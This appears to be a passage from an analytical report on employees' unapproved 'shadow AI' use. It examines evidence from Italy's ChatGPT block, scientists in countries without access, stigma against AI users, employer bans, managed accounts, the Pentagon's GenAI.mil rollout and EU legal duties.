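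The first-week figure of 8.7% and the four-week figure of 6.4% are statistically hard to tell apart because their confidence intervals overlap (about 3% to 14% and 2% to 10%). The weekly estimates don't show a steady recovery either. Compared with the week before the block, productivity was about 8% lower in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The fourth week included Liberation Day, an Italian public holiday that fell on a Tuesday. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for public holidays, but many Italians may also have taken the Monday off.

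They calculated the first-week figure to check whether VPN use had affected their results, assuming that few programmers would have started using a VPN so soon. Kreitmeir and Raschky's data makes that assumption doubtful, because VPN searches were already far above normal on the first working day. If many programmers got around the block immediately, even the 8.7% may understate how much they lost by not having ChatGPT.

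Some may also have switched to other AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still available, but Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both and are probably right. Bonabi and colleagues leave Microsoft's Bing chatbot out of their list of alternatives. GitHub Copilot, which also used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in those written in other languages. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if some people had switched to Copilot.

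A modest fall in output during the block seems more likely than no fall, because Bonabi and colleagues studied more users and covered all four weeks. The effect on beginners is unsettled. Coding tools have improved so much since 2023 that neither result is a good guide to what a programmer would lose today.

### From a country to a company

An employer can't assume that its staff would respond to a ban as Italians did. The authority acted against OpenAI, not against the people using ChatGPT, so an Italian with a VPN had no reason to fear dismissal. In the decision model described earlier, the employee gained $100 a week from the unapproved tool. Setting up a VPN would take that person half an hour, a one-time cost of $30. With no penalty, nearly anyone who found ChatGPT that useful would set one up.

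Companies have stronger controls over their own equipment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) point out that many organizations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so Italians may have used them mainly on private devices at home. Employers can also discipline employees and supply an approved tool in place of the banned one.

In another way, though, a company's ban is easier to avoid than Italy's, because OpenAI's block covered the whole country, including the personal phones that a company's web filter doesn't reach.

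The GitHub study measured how much code people produced, whereas an employer that bans chatbots mostly wants to know whether confidential information is still leaving the company. Output could recover because everyone found a workaround or because everyone obeyed and adjusted, and the company would want to respond very differently in the two cases. The data also comes from public projects, some run by volunteers, where there is less to leak.

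The Italian evidence supports a limited version of the speed explanation. When people lost a fast tool, many looked for a way to regain access within one working day. But Italians had no approved version of ChatGPT to use instead, so we can't tell from the block whether a good approved tool would have stopped them from looking for a workaround.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. Early users needed a phone number and an internet address from a permitted country to open an account. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for ChatGPT's style in preprints (research papers posted online before journal publication) to check whether scientists in such countries used it anyway.

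The researchers took thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had ChatGPT polish them. Then they trained software to distinguish the polished versions from the originals, partly by words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve" and "intricate". They tested the software on other abstracts, including 70 from papers whose authors had declared using AI, and it did better than two commercial detectors. It wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed. These rates were similar for countries with and without access to ChatGPT.

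By August 2023, the software flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. Over the whole period to March 2024, preprints whose authors all lacked access were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be flagged in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points more likely in a sample from fields such as computing, physics and mathematics. These comparisons adjust for differences between subjects and months.

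There was no significant difference in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Bao and colleagues regard this period as the cleanest, because ChatGPT was then the only major chatbot open to the public. But there was little use to detect. The software flagged only slightly more papers than it had wrongly flagged before ChatGPT existed, so those weeks can't show much about whether the restrictions worked.

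Unlike the Melbourne survey, which compared uploads only among people who used AI, these percentages cover all preprints, including those by scientists who obeyed the restriction. More than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, where scientists have a particular reason to want help with English, so the higher rate doesn't mean that prohibition made ChatGPT more popular. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern of demand.

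Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Preprints from countries without access were still 2.2 points more likely to be flagged over the whole period. Language is therefore a less convincing explanation for the entire gap, but scientists in China and South Korea may differ in other ways, such as the pressure they face to publish in English.

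Some of the flagged papers may not involve evasion. A Chinese scientist could have paid an editing company abroad that used ChatGPT legally. Baidu's Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023, and some later papers may contain its output, although the gap had already appeared by then. The software examined only abstracts, so if American scientists mostly used ChatGPT for code while Chinese scientists used it for English, the comparison would exaggerate the difference in overall use.

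Even with these doubts, a rate of 22% is hard to explain away when the false-alarm rate was under 5%. Much use clearly continued despite the restrictions. Bao and colleagues describe a market that appeared soon after ChatGPT's launch and sold ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediaries. An employee evading only an employer's ban would rarely need any of these. However, these scientists were evading OpenAI's rules and in some cases their government's, and their universities may not have objected.

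### What colleagues think of AI users

A ban gives employees a reason to hide their use of AI, but they may have other reasons to hide it even when it is allowed. In four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*) found that people who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others did see them that way.

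A poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes some of the comparisons. Participants rated employees who had help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who had other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did. The penalty isn't just for needing assistance, since AI users were judged more harshly than people who turned to a colleague or to other software, according to the Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*

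In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same code and varied only whether its supposed author had used AI. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, so they have more to lose by being open about using AI.

These experiments help explain why so many people in the Melbourne study avoided revealing their AI use. They also suggest that an employee who worries about looking lazy may prefer a personal account to a managed one because the company keeps no record of it, even if the approved tool is just as fast. This is a guess, because the participants were judging people rather than choosing between accounts.

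The penalty may also shrink as more people use AI. If only non-users are less willing to hire AI users, fewer employers will penalize them. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how employees react to colleagues whose work improves with AI, argues that once using AI is standard practice, it reveals less about a person, and people respond more to what the colleague produces. But the stigma can affect more than ratings. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that employees were less willing to help colleagues who worked with AI.

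### Whether managers can tell

A manager who wants to enforce a ban without software has to recognize AI in the finished work. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, tested this with managers at consulting firms, using one brief prepared with ChatGPT's help and one without. They told some managers about the AI use and left the others to guess. HEC Paris (2025), where Restrepo Amariles is a professor, gives the sample as 130 managers, but the paper's analysis covers 92.

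| Managers who thought AI had been used | In the brief written with AI | In the brief written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not told | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Told | 83.7% | 44.2% |

Managers who weren't told did little better than chance at detecting AI use. They thought AI had been used in about three quarters of the briefs, whether or not it had. If both kinds of brief were equally common, they would be right about 52% of the time. Being told raised that to about 70%, but 44% of those managers still suspected AI in the brief written without it.

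The percentages fit a group of only 49 managers who weren't told, and a sample that small could miss a real difference of up to about 20 points. The question also encouraged managers to suspect AI use, whereas a manager reading an ordinary report may not think about AI at all, as possibly happened with the Victorian child protection report.

Still, the results are a warning to any company that hopes managers will spot violations. Suppose employees write 20 of 100 briefs with a banned chatbot, and managers judge all 100 as the uninformed group did. They would suspect about 16 of those 20, but also about 59 of the 80 that employees wrote themselves, so nearly four out of five suspicions would be wrong.

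The findings suggest that a manager reading an employee's work probably won't detect undisclosed AI use. But if managers suspect AI in most of what they read, saying nothing doesn't protect the employee's reputation, and colleagues who never use AI may suffer the same penalty. According to HEC Paris, managers also undervalue the effort behind work when its use of AI is left to individual discretion. Requiring disclosure could reduce the confusion, although, judging by the 44%, many managers wouldn't fully believe what they were told.

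### An employer's ban has yet to be tested

None of these studies tests an employer's ban. Italy's regulator and OpenAI cut off whole countries, and the workplace experiments were about judging colleagues and disclosing AI use. To measure the effect of a company's ban, researchers would need to follow employees before and after it and compare them with similar employees who kept access, preferably in departments chosen at random. Without that comparison, a company that bans chatbots after a leak might credit the ban for an improvement that happened because the leak frightened people.

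They would also have to measure use on personal devices. Suppose 300 people at a company use personal AI accounts on their work laptops, and network records show only 60 doing so after a ban. The company might announce that the ban had cut shadow AI by 80%. If an anonymous survey then found that 150 of the other 240 had moved to their phones, the true reduction would be 30%, and the company could no longer see most of the remaining use.

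## What organizations have tried, and the evidence that it works

Many employers have restricted AI tools, bought approved ones or trained their staff, and some have released figures. The most useful figures cover blocking particular services and supplying managed accounts. Most of the material on the other responses is advice, often from firms that sell related products or services.

### Bans and restrictions

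In early 2025 Hill Dickinson, an international law firm with more than a thousand employees, told staff that it had blocked general access to several AI tools and that they would now have to request access. Its chief technology officer wrote that in seven days the firm had counted more than 32,000 hits to ChatGPT, more than 3,000 to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and almost 50,000 to the writing assistant Grammarly. Much of this use broke the firm's AI policy, according to BBC News' *Law firm restricts AI after 'significant' staff use*.

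Law Gazette reported that the firm denied this was a ban. It said the policy dated from September 2024, and it had already granted some requests. The policy prohibited uploading client information, and no client or internal files were uploaded during the week the firm monitored.

Law Gazette understood that each hit was a prompt, not a visit. If so, employees sent at most 32 prompts each to ChatGPT that week on average, and a few heavy users could have sent most of them. The count is more useful for judging the policy than the staff, because the rule had been in place for at least four months and people were still sending tens of thousands of prompts, many apparently without approval. Hill Dickinson has not published a count from after the block or said how long approval takes, so it is unclear whether use fell or moved to phones.

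A spokesperson for Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told BBC News that outlawing AI could "drive staff to use it under the radar". SiliconANGLE's *Shadow AI* (2025) describes one such case at a retail chain that blocked every generative AI website. Katie Smith, who worked there in data analytics and finance, still used a personal ChatGPT account to help write work emails, presumably on a device the chain didn't control. Her case doesn't show how many colleagues did the same or how many gave up using AI.

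Surveys about hypothetical bans don't settle this either. Built In's *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* cites a Software AG survey of 6,000 knowledge workers, in which half used unapproved AI tools and 46% said they would continue even if their employer banned them. If both figures are shares of everyone surveyed, more than nine in ten users of unapproved tools said they would defy a ban. If the 46% covers only those users, more than half said they would stop or weren't sure. It is also easier to say in a survey that you would defy a ban than to defy one at work.

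IBM's *Four ways your organization can lower the security risk from shadow AI* points out that employees find a ban easier to understand than a complicated policy on acceptable uses, but IBM objects to bans without a secure alternative. In June 2025, the US Coast Guard told its members to stop using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for work and named three federal tools they could use instead (Murray, 2025, *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*). The Coast Guard hasn't said how many members switched.

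### Blocking particular services

Netskope found that 90% of the organizations it monitors block some AI applications but not all, and that the average one actively blocks ten. It counts a block as active only if it has stopped someone who tried to use the application. Organizations most often blocked ZeroGPT, a service for detecting AI-written text (45%), and DeepSeek (43%).

Netskope considers these blocks very effective. Over the year, the number of AI applications it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600, but the number used by the average organization rose only from six to eight. If both had grown at the same rate, the average organization would have been using about 30.

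That kind of growth is hardly to be expected, though, because most people use a few well-known chatbots, and few employees had probably heard of most of the additions. Netskope also blames laxer controls for the rise from 47 to 89 applications among the 1% of organizations that use the most, but these could simply be very large organizations. A comparison with the 10% that don't block anything would have been more informative.

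The ten active blocks are better evidence, because they show that people at the average organization tried to open ten applications and couldn't, at least on that device. Without the blocks, the organization might have been using as many as 18 applications instead of eight. The effect is probably smaller, because some people would have opened an application once and never returned.

Counting applications also doesn't distinguish personal accounts from managed ones. ChatGPT counts as one application whether 500 employees use it through private logins or through the company's workspace. Only 28% of the organizations in Netskope's data had real-time controls on personal ChatGPT, although people at 77% of them used ChatGPT. Organizations therefore mostly block services that employees can easily do without.

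This may explain how blocking can work even if broad crackdowns lead employees to hide their AI use. Goyal (2026), in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*, argues that bans increase the risk. Darktrace's *What is shadow AI?* says bans often drive use onto personal devices, but gives no data. An employee who can't open ZeroGPT can try another tool or give up, but one who can't open any chatbot has much more reason to switch to a phone, as the searches for VPNs during Italy's block suggest.

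Several of the companies giving this advice sell related products. Netskope sells the blocking software, Darktrace sells security software, and IBM sells tools for governing AI, which a company that banned AI outright would hardly need.

### The move to managed accounts

Netskope's records are also the best evidence of what happened as companies supplied their own AI accounts. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, and the share with managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share who used both rose from 4% to 9%.

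People with both kinds of account are in both of the larger groups. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* confirms that the 47% includes them. The share who used only personal accounts is therefore

78% − 4% = 74% at the start

47% − 9% = 38% at the end

so it roughly halved. But the number of AI users in the average organization tripled over the same year. The table shows what that would mean for an organization that began with 100 AI users and ended with 300.

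| Accounts used | People at the start | Share at the end | People at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74 | 38% | 114 |
| Both | 4 | 9% | 27 |
| Managed only | 21 | 53% | 159 |

The first column adds up to 99 because of rounding. The number of people using only personal accounts rose by about half, from 74 to 114, although their share fell. The number with any personal account rose by about 80%, from 78 to 141.

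This calculation assumes that the tripling and the percentages describe the same people. They may not, because Netskope reports the tripling for the average organization, while the percentages seem to cover all AI users together. If the number of AI users grew more slowly at Netskope's largest customers, the real increase was smaller. But even if the total number of AI users had only doubled, the number using only personal accounts would still have risen.

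Managed accounts may still have helped a great deal. If 78% of the 300 users had kept personal accounts, 234 people would have been using them instead of 141. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of managed accounts, since some of the new users may have started using AI only because their employer provided it.

The percentages also don't show that anyone changed accounts. The share using only personal accounts would have fallen just as far if all 74 original users had carried on as before and most of the newcomers had started with a managed account.

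In Europe, the number of employees who use only personal accounts for AI seems to have fallen. Netskope's report on its European customers shows that from March 2025 to March 2026, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%, while the share with managed accounts rose from 28% to 72%. Both shares include people who use both types of account, who rose from 7% to 15% of AI users. The share of staff using AI rose from 35% to 65%. The table converts these figures to people per 100 employees.

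| Per 100 European employees | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | 25 | 18 |
| Both | 2 | 10 |
| Managed accounts only | 7 | 37 |
| No AI use | 65 | 35 |

The group relying only on personal accounts shrank by more than a quarter, or seven in every 100 employees. But about 28 in 100 had a personal account at both dates, because the group with both personal and company accounts grew by about the same number. The employees who left the personal-only group may have received a company account and kept using their own, though Netskope doesn't publish what individuals did.

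The European report puts AI use at 65% of staff and the worldwide one at 15%. The gap is so large that Netskope must have counted users differently, so the reports can be used to compare trends but not levels. The European number fell mainly because the total number of users less than doubled.

Some organizations may have introduced managed accounts and blocked personal ones at the same time, so the whole change can't be attributed to the managed accounts in those cases. Netskope could separate the two effects by comparing customers that only introduced managed accounts with customers that only blocked personal ones.

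### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

The US Department of Defense has tried supplying an approved chatbot to a workforce of about three million. Its first large attempt was NIPRGPT, which the Air Force released on the military's unclassified network in June 2024. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it and called it a "critical bridge" while commercial tools went through security reviews. NIPRGPT had 80,000 users within three months and 700,000 by the time it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

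In April 2025 the Army, which had its own chatbot, blocked NIPRGPT on its networks because of concerns about cybersecurity and data.

The replacement, GenAI.mil, launched on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Lopez (2025) reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* that it was immediately available on the desktops of all military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Some employees who got a pop-up invitation wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test.

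The Air Force then closed NIPRGPT on 31 December, giving users three weeks to move their work. It provided no export tool and acknowledged in a memo that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Employees who relied on NIPRGPT had good reason to look for other tools, including unapproved ones.

Many people used the new platform. In September 2026 a senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. He added that only about 80,000 had used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported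 a higher figure. The 1.7 million was probably out of date, because a platform's total users can't be fewer than its users in a single week.

Using 80,000 as the starting figure overstates the growth, making it look more than twentyfold. NIPRGPT alone had reached that number by the autumn of 2024, and 700,000 people eventually used it. The new platform has attracted between two and three times that many.

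These figures show that a very large employer can get more than half its workforce to try an approved tool within a year. They don't show whether shadow AI fell, because the department hasn't published counts of unapproved use from before or after the launch. Staff may still have reasons to use their own accounts. For example, guidance for Marines in Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform* allows GenAI.mil only on government equipment, so a Marine with only a personal phone has no approved way to use it.

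### Faster approval

ChatGPT took much longer than Gemini to reach GenAI.mil. The department announced it on 9 February 2026, but staff could not use it until 31 August. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the delay to months of security testing. Staff had Gemini in the meantime, just as they had NIPRGPT while earlier commercial tools were under review. An interim tool lets employees use AI sooner without rushing the review of other tools.

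Anthropic's Claude wasn't added to the Pentagon's generative AI portal. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Anthropic wanted contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, and the department refused them. A faster security review wouldn't have given employees who preferred Claude access to it.

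In an ordinary company, the number of requests may matter more than the time each review takes. Suppose employees submit 40 requests for AI tools a month and reviewers can handle 30. After a year, 120 requests are waiting, and a new one will take four months. If the company decides in advance that tools that never receive confidential data don't need a full review, and this covers half the requests, reviewers receive only 20 a month. They can then clear the backlog in a year at the same pace.

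The most direct survey evidence on this comes from Ricoh, which sells office equipment and IT services. In its 2026 survey, 45% of workers said they used unapproved AI tools at least monthly to get work done quickly, and 53% said they used them because approved tools created extra work and friction, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026). The 53% may be a share of only those who use unapproved tools, in which case it could be as little as a quarter of all workers. Unlike most surveys on the subject, Ricoh's compares unapproved tools with approved ones rather than with no AI.

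Emmanuelle Vaast, dean of McGill University's management faculty, told Canadian HR Reporter that companies usually leave approval of AI tools to IT departments, which focus on security and can't always anticipate what employees need. Vaast recommends involving human resources staff and employees. That could improve the choice of tools, but adding people to every decision could also slow approval.

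Approving AI tools faster probably reduces unapproved use, at least among people who have no approved tool or a very inconvenient one. Ricoh's answers suggest this, as does the fall in the number of people in Europe who rely only on personal accounts. But no employer has published figures on unapproved use before and after speeding up its approvals, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Much of the use would remain. About 21% of Netskope's European users with a managed account also used a personal one, down from 25% a year earlier. Some may have used it for personal tasks such as planning holidays, which do the employer little harm. Others may want a model the company hasn't bought. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, describes workers choosing outside tools because they seem faster and more capable. The Community Bank employee who uploaded customer data already had an approved tool. Employees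 who want to hide how they work would also have little reason to switch to an account their employer can inspect.

### Warnings, training and amnesties

On-screen warnings appear just as an employee is about to make a mistake, and they can point to the approved tool. Netskope reports that 77% of organizations now have real-time controls on data going to personal applications of all kinds, up from 70%. These controls include warnings, but Netskope doesn't say how often people stop after seeing one.

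A company can't tell from the number of warnings alone whether they reduce the confidential data employees send to AI tools. If the number falls from 1,000 a month to 400, employees may be sending less confidential data, or they may have learned to avoid the words that trigger a warning. To test the effect, the company could show warnings to a random half of its staff, silently record the same events for the other half, and check samples of what both groups sent.

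The evidence on training is discouraging but weak. People Managing People reports that 40% of employees recalled AI training and 40% used unapproved tools every day, though these may be largely different people. It also cites research in which people who said they understood AI security requirements were more likely to use unapproved tools regularly. They may have become confident enough to rely on their own judgement, but people who use AI a lot also have more reason to learn the rules, so training may not have changed their behaviour. The Melbourne study found a similar pattern, which could also be explained either way.

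Only 14% of employees in a Unily survey called their organization's AI policy "very clear", and 39% said unapproved tools were easy to use, according to SiliconANGLE. A short lesson on the company's own rules seems more promising than another introduction to chatbots. DefenseScoop reported that the US military's GenAI.mil launched without formal training or comprehensive guides, although its rules prohibited uploading personal data.

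In an AI amnesty, employees can disclose their unapproved AI use within a set period without being punished. They typically report which tools they use, for what purposes and with what business data, according to TechTarget. Built In argues that the smartest companies are already doing this, but neither article gives figures on how many employees came forward or what they did afterwards.

The broader idea is to learn from employees' hidden use of technology, as BankAmerica did with its staff's personal computers in 1982. The MIT report, quoted by the security company Kaspersky, similarly advises finding out which personal AI tools are valuable before buying alternatives.

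An amnesty removes the penalty for past use but gives employees no reward for describing it, and some will still fear being given more work. They might say more if the company promised to buy the most useful tools, or let them keep some of the time they save.

### How many organizations have a policy

Estimates of policy coverage range widely, mainly because they measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Among whom | Result |
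|---|---|---|
| A finished AI policy | Breached organizations in IBM's 2026 study | 32% |
| Employees who believe their company has AI policies | Office staff of large companies in PagerDuty's survey | 86% |
| Enforceable data rules for AI applications | Organizations monitored by Netskope | 50% |
| Blocking of some AI applications | Organizations monitored by Netskope | 90% |
| Employees who find the policy "very clear" | Respondents to Unily's survey | 14% |

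Among Netskope's organizations, 90% block at least one application but only 50% have enforceable rules on what data staff may send to the permitted ones, so at least 40% block applications without having such rules. These organizations can stop an employee from opening DeepSeek, but they may not notice if someone pastes a customer list into ChatGPT.

### Legal duties and limits

An employer is responsible for personal data whether or not it approved the tool. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a contract with any firm that processes personal data on its behalf, setting out how the firm will do so. A managed account can come with such a contract, but an employee's private account doesn't. An upload to a private account may also count as a personal data breach, which the company must usually report to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it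 unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company that promises not to punish employees who come forward in an amnesty may therefore still have to report some of what they disclose.

The GDPR also limits how employers look for shadow AI. Logs of what employees type are personal data, so the company needs a lawful reason to collect them, must tell staff, and may not collect more than it needs. The EU's AI Act leaves these rules in place. It also allows countries and collective agreements to give workers stronger protection when employers use AI (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). AI software that monitors and evaluates workers can count as high-risk under the Act. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for many systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

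The Act's rule on AI literacy already applies. The EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. The rule originally required employers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Employers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. National authorities have been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, according to 9am.works, a site for freelancers.

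The duty is fairly light. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that companies don't need standardized courses, certificates or an AI officer, although it recommends that they record what they do. It warns that a lack of literacy could count as a breach of a company's duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

It is less certain how far the duty extends to shadow AI. The duty falls on "deployers", which the Act defines as people or organizations using an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. An employer could argue that a chatbot it had prohibited was never under its authority. That argument would be much harder to make if managers knew staff were using the chatbot and let them continue.
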